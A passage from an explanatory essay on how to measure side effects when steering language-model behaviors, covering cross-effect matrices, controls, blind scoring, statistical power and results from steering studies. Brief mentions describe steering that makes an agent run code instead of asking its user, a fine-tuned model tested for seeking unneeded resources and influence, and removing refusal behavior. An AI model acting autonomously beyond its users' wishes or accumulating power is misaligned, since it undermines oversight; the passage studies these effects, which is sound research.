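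The bipartite view also allows the number of vectors to differ from the number of behaviors. Ong and colleagues had 52 working vectors for each of two models and 47 for a third, but measured all 67 behaviors in each model. If behaviors were the units, nobody could treat the ones without a working vector. The bipartite view makes it easy to include a random direction too, as a vector that isn't matched to any behavior.

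### One formula for all three

Whichever units one chooses, the quantity to estimate is the same:

τ_ij(α) = E[S_j(x; αv_i) − S_j(x; 0)]

Here v_i is the vector built for behavior i, α is the steering strength, and S_j(x; αv_i) is the score on behavior j when the steered model answers prompt x. S_j(x; 0) is the score without steering. E is the average over prompts and over the randomness in the model's sampling. τ is the effect on the target behavior when i = j, and a collateral effect otherwise.

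Arranged in a table, these numbers form a cross-effect matrix. The one below uses invented figures, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Steered toward | Honesty | Concision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +20 | −8 | −12 |
| Concision | −5 | +30 | +10 |
| Confidence | −11 | +4 | +25 |

Each diagonal entry is the direct effect of an intervention on the behavior it targets. The other entries in a row are the outward spillovers of that intervention. For example, steering toward concision lowers honesty by 5 and raises confidence by 10, which matters to a developer who wants shorter answers. The other entries in a column are the inward spillovers on one behavior. The two interventions that don't target honesty lower it by 5 and 11, which matters to someone responsible for keeping the model honest.

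Averages can hide these effects. The outward spillovers of concision average (−5 + 10)/2 = +2.5, which looks harmless because a loss and a gain partly cancel. Averaged over the whole table, the outward and inward effects are both −22/6, or about −3.7. They must be equal in a square table with every entry filled in, because each behavior has the same number of neighbours, so the useful comparisons are between individual rows or columns.

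A researcher also has to measure each pair in both directions. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

The matrix depends on the steering strength, α. If the effects grow in proportion to α, one slope for each pair of behaviors describes them, but the proportionality fails once the text starts to break down. Ong and colleagues fit these slopes, but the range of strengths that leaves the text intact differs from one vector to another, so they report the total change in score across that range.

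### Steering toward two behaviors at once

Suppose the company wants its assistant to be both honest and concise, and adds both vectors. This table shows the change in the honesty score compared with the unsteered model.

| | Without concision steering | With concision steering |
|---|---|---|
| Without honesty steering | 0 | −5 |
| With honesty steering | +20 | +12 |

Honesty steering on its own has a direct effect of +20 on honesty. Concision steering has an indirect effect of −5 on honesty, and the two vectors together have a total effect of +12. In a model that the company already steers toward concision, the direct effect of honesty steering is therefore 12 − (−5) = +17. As with the cholera vaccine, the effects add up to the total when taken in order, with −5 for concision and then +17 for honesty.

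Adding the two separate effects gives 20 − 5 = 15, but the combined effect is 12. The interaction is therefore 12 − 15 = −3, so each vector's effect on honesty is 3 points lower when the other is present. Concision steering lowers honesty by 5 points on its own, but by 20 − 12 = 8 points in a model that is also steered toward honesty. This may be because the later layers are nonlinear, because the score is close to its maximum, or because the two vectors together push the activations far enough from their usual range to damage the text.

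A cross-effect matrix contains the 20 and the −5 but not the 12, so it cannot reveal an interaction. Measuring every combination is impossible, since 52 vectors form 1,326 pairs and can be switched on or off in about 4.5 quadrillion ways. Predicting the effect of an unmeasured combination therefore requires an exposure mapping. The simplest one assumes that the separate effects add, which in this example would give 15 instead of 12.

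*Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (Xu and Forastiere, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a mapping can be wrong. It can leave out units whose treatment matters or combine the right units by the wrong rule. In a laboratory, the researcher knows which vectors are active, so the rule is the main worry. In a deployed product, an instruction to "be brief" or an earlier round of training may act as a treatment that nobody recorded.

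### A control that economists rarely have

Economists have to compare treated people with different, untreated people, and spillover can make the untreated group a poor comparison because the treatment affects them too. A model can answer the same prompt with and without the steering vector. Steering one run doesn't affect the other, so the unsteered answer shows what the same model does without the intervention.

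The two answers can still differ by chance, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, remove this source of difference by reusing the same random numbers for both answers. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score. The method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the candidate with the highest sum. This gives every token exactly its usual probability.

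Suppose the model scores "surely" at 1.0 and "perhaps" at 0.5, adds random numbers of 0.2 and 0.9, and writes the word with the higher sum. The sums are 1.2 and 1.4, so it writes "perhaps". If steering raises the score of "surely" to 1.4 and the random numbers stay the same, the sums are 1.6 and 1.4, and the model writes "surely". Steering caused the change, because nothing else was different. The method can also start from an existing text and infer random numbers that would have produced it.

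Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to models including GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, with interventions that included steering and editing stored facts. They found considerable side effects. For example, interventions on gender changed completions unrelated to gender.

The method is limited because other ways of drawing tokens give the same probabilities but match steered and unsteered texts differently. A statement such as "this answer would have kept its hedge without steering" therefore depends on an assumption about how the randomness works. The average effect τ doesn't depend on that assumption, because it is the steered model's average score minus the unsteered model's, regardless of how one matches the texts.

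### Untargeted behaviors as a false control

The direct effect of steering is the change in the targeted behavior compared with the same behavior in the unsteered model. In the invented matrix, steering toward concision raised concision by 30 points and confidence by 10, so the direct effect is 30. A researcher who thinks of behaviors as units may use confidence as the control because nobody steered it. This would subtract the spillover from the direct effect and give 30 − 10 = 20.

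This is the same mistake as comparing recipients of cash in Kenya with neighbours whom the programme had made poorer, which overstated the gain. Here the spillover is positive, so the comparison understates the effect. If steering had lowered confidence by 10, the comparison would have given 40.

The figure of 20 does measure how much more the target changed than the rest. Pan and colleagues subtract off-target effects to measure how selective their steering is. But a gain of 30 with a spillover of 10 gives the same result as a gain of 5 with a spillover of −15, so researchers should also report the gain and the spillover separately.

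The subtraction could give the right effect in one case, where the style of the steered text leads the judge to add ten points to every score. Concision would then have risen by only 20 points. This assumes that the judge inflated the concision and confidence scores equally, and the two scores alone are not enough to confirm that. Steering along a random direction would help show whether any disturbance of the same size raises the scores.

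### Where the comparison strains

Pan and colleagues call their analogy with causal inference "structural rather than exact". In the classical studies, spillover passes between separate units, such as people in a network, while in theirs it passes between dimensions of the same response. This is an objection to treating behaviors as units. It affects what estimates of τ mean, but researchers can still estimate τ for any two scores with an experiment on prompts.

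Behaviors can overlap by definition, unlike two people's cholera infections, which are separate events even if one caused the other. For example, leaving out caveats may raise a response's score on a concision rubric and lower its score on a rubric for expressed uncertainty. If steering removes one caveat, the judge then records the change twice, as a direct effect on concision and as a spillover on uncertainty. Galizzi and Whitmarsh exclude such cases by requiring that the two behaviors not be components of a single behavior.

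It can be hard to separate one behavior of a model from another. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, every vector mainly raised autonomy and lowered deference, whichever trait it targeted. An agent that acts on its own more often will tend to defer less, so these two traits may be largely the same. But the vectors changed the agent's actions in different ways. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With the autonomy vector, 48% ran code, and with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. Counts of specific actions revealed differences between the vectors that were hidden in the broad trait scores.

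The framework also fits poorly because nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviors to sample from, whereas villagers exist before a study begins and a researcher can draw a random sample of them. The average spillover therefore depends on which behaviors the researcher lists. In the invented matrix, the average outward spillover of concision is +2.5. If the researcher replaced "confidence" with three near-synonyms that each rose by 10, the average would become (−5 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = +6.25, although the model had not changed.

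Ong and colleagues used a fixed taxonomy of 67 behaviors covering seven groups of uses, from coding assistance to safety-sensitive requests. A fixed list makes it harder to pick behaviors that give a striking result, but the average over those 67 still isn't an estimate for behaviors in general. Tests limited to the list will also miss any change that nobody thought to include. Galizzi and Whitmarsh see the same weakness in experiments on people, and recommend combining them with participants' own accounts to find unexpected spillovers. For a model, the nearest equivalent is probably to read many of the steered answers.

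Finally, some spillovers are welcome. *Behavioral spillover between the use of reusable shopping bags and recycling* notes that sustainability researchers often hope for spillovers because one campaign could then improve several habits, although critics find such effects weak and inconsistent. Pan and colleagues also let a user strengthen two related values together. A matrix with zeros everywhere off the diagonal is therefore not always the goal. If steering toward honesty left a model just as unwilling to admit doubt, we would have reason to question whether it had become more honest.

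## How should an experiment measure collateral change?

To learn whether steering an assistant toward concision makes it hedge less, a researcher can estimate the cross-effect τ by running every prompt with and without the steering vector. The researcher also needs to run each prompt with a random vector of the same size, because almost any large change to the activations changes the text.

### A control for disturbance

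Suppose hedging averages 2.9 without steering, 2.4 with the concision vector and 2.8 with random directions. The vector's total effect is −0.5, which is the change users would notice. Any perturbation of the same size would probably have caused about −0.1 of that, which leaves −0.4 for the concision direction itself.

A single random direction is a poor control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering the open model OLMo toward or away from a narrative feature labelled "social". At one strength, the one random direction lowered that feature by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with the random direction, steering toward the feature raised it by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24 points, so the baseline determines which intervention looks stronger.

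With many random directions, a researcher can report both their average effect and their spread. A formal test needs a lot of them, because the smallest possible p-value with B random directions is 1/(B + 1), reached when the real vector has a larger effect than all of them. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) drew 20 directions of each kind for every steering setting, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, and it treated the comparison as descriptive. Testing 66 behaviors with the Bonferroni correction explained below would take 1,319 random directions. For a long list of behaviors, the random runs are more useful for showing how much disturbance to expect than for formal testing.

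Two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matches directions by KL divergence rather than by length. KL divergence measures how far steering moves the next-token probabilities. If the unsteered model gives two words 50% each and the steered model gives them 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1. *SteerCheck* measures it on neutral prompts and adjusts each direction's strength until the divergences agree. The comparison then shows whether the concision vector changes hedging more than other directions that disrupt the model equally on neutral prompts.

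Another control computes the vector in the same way but scrambles the labels. For each pair of texts, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether to swap "concise" and "verbose", then takes the difference of means. Luo and colleagues found that a scrambled vector can still closely resemble the real one. In their main experiment, a quarter of the scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, whereas random directions were nearly at right angles to it. Four of the 320 scrambled vectors had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had similarities above 0.8. Scrambled vectors point toward the real one as often as away from it, so their effects can average close to zero, as they did in Raj's experiments, even when individual effects are large. A researcher who uses this control should therefore report the spread of the effects and the similarities along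 with the average.

Running the unsteered model twice also helps check the analysis, because the true difference between the two runs is zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for 40 model configurations in a study of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). On one set of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A much higher number would have suggested a fault in the analysis.

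### Several strengths, stopping before breakdown

A researcher who tests only one steering strength can miss a change that appears only under stronger steering, or mistake incoherent text for a collateral change. Testing about five strengths shows how each behavior changes as steering increases. The researcher should decide in advance what counts as incoherent text and exclude any strength beyond that point. Ong and colleagues, for example, exclude strengths that raise the text's perplexity under the unsteered model by more than 20%.

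The cutoff can affect which method looks best. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect at steering strengths where fluency and prompt adherence both exceed 85 out of 100. In a test of steering toward emotions, raising the cutoff from 75 to 90 reduced the measured effect of Contrastive Activation Addition by 94 percentage points and that of the paper's own method by 64. The effect of SEA, a weak method, did not fall because its text already met the stricter cutoff. Reporting results under two or three cutoffs would show how much the comparison depends on the cutoff.

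The researcher should also choose the intervention's strength on one set of prompts and measure its effects on another. Otherwise a strength may look harmless only because it happened to do well on the prompts used to choose it. Raj selected strengths that appeared to lower accuracy on three benchmarks by at most one percentage point, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and then tested them on new questions. Of the 24 selected settings, 23 still changed the target behavior, but only 9 met the same accuracy limit. Some of the other 15 may have missed it because of uncertainty in the second test rather than a real loss of accuracy.

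An experiment must compare two steering methods at the same effect on the target. Suppose that, at their default strengths, method A raises concision by 20 points and lowers hedging by 0.30, while method B raises concision by 15 and lowers hedging by 0.25. If A at a lower strength raises concision by 10 and lowers hedging by 0.10, linear interpolation between A's two results gives a 0.20 drop in hedging at a 15-point gain in concision. At that gain, A lowers hedging less than B does, although it lowers hedging more at the default strengths.

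A convenient way to do this, described in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is to halve the range of strengths repeatedly (a binary search) until coherence is close to a chosen level, and then interpolate. The same search works for a chosen gain in concision. Yang and colleagues instead plot side effects against target effect over each method's whole range of strengths, which is better when nobody knows in advance how much concision the product needs.

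### Prompts on which the behavior can change

An assistant has little reason to hedge when someone asks it to add 17 and 25. If its hedging score on such prompts is 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, steering can lower it by at most 0.1. Including many of these prompts also dilutes a change on other prompts. If the score falls by 0.3 on 40 prompts and stays at 1 on the other 60, the average fall is 0.12.

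Each behavior needs prompts on which it appears sometimes but not always, so that the experiment can detect both increases and decreases. For hedging, these might be questions about drug interactions or uncertain historical dates. Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts, including coding problems and angry complaints, to give the behaviors they measured a chance to appear.

Researchers can choose prompts by looking at unsteered answers, but they should then generate new unsteered answers for the comparison. If they choose prompts whose answers hedge a lot, they will include some for which the model happened to hedge more than usual. A second answer to those prompts will hedge less on average, even without steering, so reusing the first answer as the baseline would make steering appear to reduce hedging.

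Collateral changes can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested whether it would decline resources and influence it didn't need. With step-by-step reasoning on, it gave the desired answer 1.2 points less often than a model trained only on correct advice, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. Steering may not behave the same way, but this result is a good reason to test a steered model both with and without reasoning if users will be able to switch reasoning off.

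### Blind scoring

The judge should see the answers in random order, without labels identifying the model that produced them. Raj hid both the model and the steering condition from the judge. Blinding has limits, because a judge can often tell a concise answer from a normal one by length alone.

A second judge from another model family can reveal errors specific to the first, but it may share some of the first judge's biases, so people should also rate a sample blind. In Kaplan's study, the author labelled 20 answers and an AI assistant labelled 60. The automatic scorer matched these labels on 96% of the answers that took a clear position, which is encouraging, though a model did most of the checking. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic judge with three human raters. The judge failed the comparison, so they treated the results that relied on it as only descriptive.

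As Kaplan argues, a judge's bias cancels out when it is the same before and after a change, but steering may alter the bias. If steering shortens answers and the judge tends to miss hedges in short ones, its ratings will show a larger fall in hedging than human ratings would. The sample rated by people should therefore include both the steered and the unsteered answer to each prompt. If human ratings fall from 2.9 to 2.6 and the judge's fall from 2.9 to 2.4, the judge has overstated the change by 0.2, even though its ratings of the unsteered answers are accurate.

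### Paired differences and related prompts

For each prompt i, let d_i be the steered score minus the unsteered score. The average of the d_i estimates τ, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

SE = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of prompts. Suppose scores in each run have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two runs have a correlation of 0.5 because some prompts attract more hedges than others. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.05. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give √(0.25 + 0.25)/10, or about 0.07. Pairing gives as much precision here as doubling the number of prompts.

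*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variance of the differences into real variation in the effect between prompts and randomness in individual answers. If the total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.09 from prompts and 0.16 from answers, averaging four answers per prompt in each run reduces it to 0.09 + 0.16/4 = 0.13 and the standard error to 0.036. More answers per prompt cannot bring the standard error below 0.03, because the variation between prompts remains. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make answers less random, because doing so can change the behavior under study. Improving the judge may not help much, since the scorer accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons.

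The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Four paraphrases of one question about drug doses are not, since steering will probably affect them in similar ways. With m prompts per question and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 100 prompts are 25 questions with four paraphrases each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.08, as if there were only 40 independent prompts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports 13 repetitions of each programming task, with design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, 13 repetitions provide barely more information than one, so only more tasks would improve precision.

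One remedy is to compute the standard error from each question's average. Another is the bootstrap, which redraws whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average thousands of times. Kaplan redraws questions together with their six paraphrases, and *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of removing refusal, redraws whole weeks of data. Miller found that ignoring how questions were grouped in one reading test made the standard error a third of its correct size.

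The experiment also tests only one steering vector, however many prompts it uses. The standard error measures how precisely the researcher has estimated that vector's effects. A claim about steering toward concision in general would need several vectors built from different texts.

### Response length

If concision steering reduces hedging by shortening the answers, length is a mediator, a variable through which the intervention affects the outcome. In the earlier example, steering shortened answers from 300 words to 150 and reduced the hedges per answer from 4 to 3, so the total effect is −1 hedge per answer. But hedges per 100 words rose from 1.3 to 2, so the steered model hedges more by that measure.

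Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. A company deciding whether to release the assistant needs the total effect, because users will read the short answers as they are. A researcher who wants to know whether the vector changes hedging other than by shortening answers needs the effect adjusted for length. Finding no effect after this adjustment does not show that the assistant is as cautious as before.

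The adjustment is also harder than it looks. Suppose easy questions normally get 200 words and 1 hedge, and hard questions get 400 words and 3 hedges. Steering halves every answer and leaves the number of hedges alone:

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 200 words, 1 hedge | 100 words, 1 hedge |
| Hard question | 400 words, 3 hedges | 200 words, 3 hedges |

Steering's total effect on the number of hedges is zero for both kinds of question. But an analyst who compares answers of equal length will compare the hard question's steered answer with the easy question's unsteered answer, and conclude that steering adds two hedges. Randomizing the steering doesn't prevent this error, because steering determines which answers have 200 words.

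Comparing answers to the same question removes this error, but other factors can still affect both length and hedging. Ong and colleagues use only unsteered answers to estimate how scores depend on length, then subtract the part predicted by length from every score. This assumes that length and hedging are related in the same way in steered answers. Imposing a word limit on the unsteered model changes length directly, but the instruction itself may make the model less cautious. The total effect can be estimated without these assumptions, so it should be the main result, with any adjusted estimate reported separately.

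### How small a change can the experiment detect?

Researchers usually call a change significant if they would see one at least that large less than 5% of the time when the true change is zero. With a normal approximation, the observed change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing this test, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors away. The smallest detectable change is therefore

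(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

for 100 independent prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5. A fall in hedging from 2.9 to 2.4 would be easy to detect, but a fall to 2.8 could easily go unnoticed.

Studies of collateral change test many behaviors. If a study measures 67 behaviors, one of them the target, and steering changes none of the other 66, about three of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance. With independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 97%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a change counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/66, or 0.00076. The estimated change must then be at least 3.37 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and the smallest detectable change rises from 0.14 to (3.37 + 0.84) × 0.05 = 0.21. Detecting a change of 0.14 would take about 226 prompts instead of 100.

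The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged behaviors. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests, and flags the behaviors with the k smallest p-values.

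Suppose five behaviors have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.01, so it flags only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the p-values, in order, with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and flags the first four. If Benjamini–Hochberg flags 20 of 66 behaviors, the effective threshold is about 0.015, and about one of the 20 could be a false alarm.

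| Tests | p-value required | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 behavior | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 3 behaviors, Bonferroni | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| 66 behaviors, Benjamini–Hochberg, 20 flagged | about 0.015 | about 0.16 |
| 66 behaviors, Bonferroni | 0.00076 | 0.21 |

For a broad search that will be followed by a closer look at the flagged behaviors, controlling the false discovery rate is usually the better choice. The guarantee is only approximate here, because the scores for all the behaviors come from the same answer and some of them move in opposite directions. For a claim about one particular behavior, such as "steering toward concision reduces hedging", naming a few main outcomes before seeing the data and applying a strict correction to those works better. Either way, the correction has to cover every test, including those that showed no effect. The software library *evalci* (2026)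 corrects across all the comparisons it runs.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose steering lowers hedging by 0.10. With a standard error of 0.05, a test of hedging alone has about a 52% chance of detecting the change. After a Bonferroni correction over 66 behaviors, the chance is about 9%. A finding of no significant change in hedging would then reflect the weakness of the test, and a table full of such results could make a harmful intervention look safe.

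To support a claim of no important change, the researcher needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, which the researcher should choose before seeing the results. The data must then rule out both a fall and a rise larger than the margin. In practice, the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate, must lie entirely within the margin. With a margin of 0.1 and the same 100 prompts, the observed change must be smaller than

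0.1 − 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.018

in either direction. This is a demanding standard. Even if steering has no effect on hedging, chance alone will push the observed change beyond 0.018 about 72% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about 214 prompts. With a Bonferroni correction over 66 behaviors and only 100 prompts, no result could pass, not even an observed change of exactly zero.

If there is no obvious margin, researchers can report the smallest margin that the data would satisfy, which Kaplan calls an equivalence bound. For an observed change of −0.06, the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to +0.02, so the bound is 0.14. Readers can then decide whether a fall of 0.14 in hedging would matter.

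A change can also be statistically significant and still be within the margin. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error is 0.01, so an observed drop of 0.04 would be clearly both different from zero and smaller than the margin of 0.1.

### Several interventions at once

A researcher can study several vectors together with a factorial design, which runs every combination of them. In the earlier table for honesty and concision steering, honesty steering raised the honesty score by 20 points on its own and by 17 alongside concision steering, so its average effect is 18.5 points and the interaction is −3.

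Every answer in a factorial design contributes to the estimates for both vectors, so one experiment can replace two. Interactions are harder to measure. If the four groups of answers are independent and equally large, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either average effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many answers as detecting an average effect of the same size. With more vectors, an experiment can still estimate the average effects from a selected fraction of the combinations if some of the interactions are negligible.

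A design from economics may help when there are too many vectors to study every combination. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) analyses randomized saturation designs. These two-stage trials randomly assign each village a saturation, which is the share of residents to be treated, and then randomly choose which residents to treat.

For steering, blocks of prompts replace the villages and vectors replace the residents. Suppose there are 20 vectors. The researcher randomly assigns each block to have 0, 5 or 15 active vectors, then randomly picks which ones. Among blocks where the honesty vector is off, the change in honesty from 0 to 5 to 15 active vectors is the average spillover from steering other behaviors. Among blocks with the same number of active vectors, the difference in honesty between those with the honesty vector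 on and those with it off is the vector's direct effect at that number.

The number of vectors also affects the size of the push. Five vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other add up to a vector of length 2.2, and fifteen add up to one of length 3.9. Each level therefore needs its own random-direction control of the same total length. Because the design averages over which other vectors are active, it can show that honesty falls as their number grows but not which of them is responsible. A factorial experiment on a few suspected pairs would be a sensible next step.

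Measuring spillovers in this way reduces the precision of the basic treatment effect. Baird and colleagues calculate standard errors for 100 villages of ten people, where outcomes within a village have a correlation of 0.1:

| Design | Spillover on untreated people | Standard error of the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone in half the villages | Cannot estimate it | 0.087 |
| Treat half the people in 55 villages | Estimates it at one saturation | 0.097 |
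| Treat 21% in 33 villages and 88% in 39 | Estimates how it varies with saturation | 0.104 |

The standard error of the treatment effect is 7% higher in the third design than in the second, and that of the average spillover is about 13% higher. Offsetting these losses would take roughly 15% more villages for the treatment effect and 28% more for the spillover. Baird and colleagues prove that, for a given share of treated people and of untreated villages, the loss grows with the variation in saturation, the same variation that lets researchers measure how spillovers depend on saturation. If a researcher has good reason to think spillover hardly varies with saturation, a single saturation is the better choice.

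The loss depends on the correlation within villages and disappears when that correlation is zero. Experiments on models can reduce the loss by subtracting each prompt's unsteered score, which removes the correlation that arises because the prompts in a block are similar. The prompts still share one set of active vectors, which may have an unusual effect, so the analysis should treat the block as the unit. Drawing a new set for every prompt removes this problem, but it is less convenient when the software applies the same steering to a whole batch.

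The best saturations depend on how interference works. Baird and colleagues assume it stays within villages. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, allow it to cross between groups and study the plain difference between treated and untreated averages. Without interference, the most precise design either treats the same share of every group or treats whole groups at a time, but they find that the best design can lie between these two when there is interference. A small pilot experiment with a few active vectors is therefore worth running before choosing the saturations for a large one.

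## How much else changes when a language model is steered?

Steering one behavior of a small open model usually changes many others, though most of the changes are modest. Ong and colleagues measured a cross-effect matrix for each of three models. Between 33% and 50% of the off-target effects they tested were statistically significant, depending on the model.

### Sixty-seven behaviors in three models

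The models were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 4, 12 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests. For each steering vector, Ong and colleagues tried five strengths, from steering away from the behavior to steering toward it, and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. This produced about 128,000 answers per model, and the judge scored each one on all 67 behaviors.

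For each prompt, they fitted a straight line through the 20 scores s at strengths α. Its slope is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose hedging scores 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope is 0.1 per unit of strength. They averaged the slopes over prompts and multiplied by the width of the range, which here gives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points. Since the range covers steering in both directions, the change from the unsteered model to the strongest steering one way is only half of that, or 0.2.

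To decide which effects were real, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target effects tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size of significant effects | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

On average, steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 of the other 66. About 56 of the 1,124 effects in the smallest model could be false alarms, too few to change the average much. The median effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and a user comparing the steered model with the unsteered one would see about half of that. Some effects were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward explaining the policy behind a refusal raised its initiative (how often it volunteers unrequested suggestions)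 by 1.09 points across the steering range. Steering it toward minimal answers lowered its use of examples by 0.92 points.

The main results were similar when Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86, and at least 99% of the 100 largest effects kept their sign. The matrices are much less reliable for showing how effects differ between prompt sets, such as coding and complaints. In Gemma-3-4B, these differences had a correlation of only 0.28 between the halves.

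The random-direction control gave an encouraging result. Random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median significant effect. But the control covered only six cells and one random seed, so it gives almost no idea of how much the effect varies between random directions.

A slope also misses any change that is the same in both directions. If hedging scored 2.5 without steering and 2.3 at both extremes, the slope would be zero, even though strong steering either way lowered the score by 0.2 points. Ong and colleagues tested for curvature and found only a little, but they tested only the significant effects, and a symmetric change would not be among them.

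In the human check described earlier, the judge met the standard on four of fifteen behaviors: harmful-intent detection, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. This matters most for the largest effects, because six of the nine strongest in Gemma-3-4B were measured on initiative or the use of examples, where the judge did not meet the standard. Only one of the nine, the effect of steering analogies on simplicity, involves two behaviors that passed. The check used one rater and 20 answers per behavior, so it doesn't prove the judge wrong about initiative, but it makes the exact size of the largest effects less trustworthy than the finding that effects are common.

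### One pattern behind many of the changes

The 1,124 significant effects overlap, because in all three models a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. The pattern ranges from answers with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching to answers that are punchier and keep to what the user asked. Ong and colleagues call it a trade-off between elaboration and terseness. Steering an assistant toward concision probably moves it toward the terse end, so a company that does this should expect fewer examples and fewer suggestions.

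To count the patterns, they used the participation ratio. If each pattern k explains a share p_k of the variance, the ratio is

1 / Σp_k²

The score is 1 when one pattern accounts for all the variance, and 1/(4 × 0.0625) = 4 when four patterns account for 25% each. With the measured behaviors on a common scale, the three matrices scored 4.6 to 4.9. Shuffled versions scored 23 to 26.

The vectors that lengthened answers most scored highest on the pattern, but the pattern still explained 71 to 76% of the variance after the adjustment for length described earlier. So it doesn't seem to arise simply because the judge gives longer answers higher marks on everything. In unsteered text, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, so the rubrics don't all measure the same thing. The researchers also checked for pairs of behaviors that exclude each other by definition.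 These pairs made up 12.8% of the significant effects in Gemma-3-4B, close to their 13.3% share of all pairs, so overlapping definitions don't seem to be producing the effects.

The pattern describes the matrix as a whole better than its individual entries. For 43 to 50% of significant effects, depending on the model, most of the effect remains after removing the pattern. Effects on the four core safety behaviors come mostly from outside the pattern in the Gemma models, but mostly from within it in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who saw verbosity and refusal move together in Qwen could therefore be badly wrong to expect the same in Gemma.

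Some behaviors are easy to disturb, so the size of an effect depends more on which behavior is measured than on which vector is used. The behavior explains 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, while the vector explains only 5 to 15%.

Steering one behavior can raise a second while steering the second lowers the first. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs, depending on the model (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B). A stricter test that required both signs to hold confirmed all 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 in Qwen2.5-7B. No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict these opposite signs, because the similarity is the same whichever behavior is steered.

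### Nine kinds of safety behavior

Few of the 67 behaviors concern safety. Siu and colleagues used 18 datasets to build *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark covering nine safety-related categories: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviors, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgment. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, to hallucinate less and to show less bias, and each time measured the behaviors they weren't targeting.

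They compared five methods. DIM and ACE both compute a difference of means and project it out, but ACE then sets the component to a typical level instead of leaving it at zero. CAA adds a difference of means. PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

Two formulas summarize the results. If y is a dataset's score before steering and y′ its score after, then

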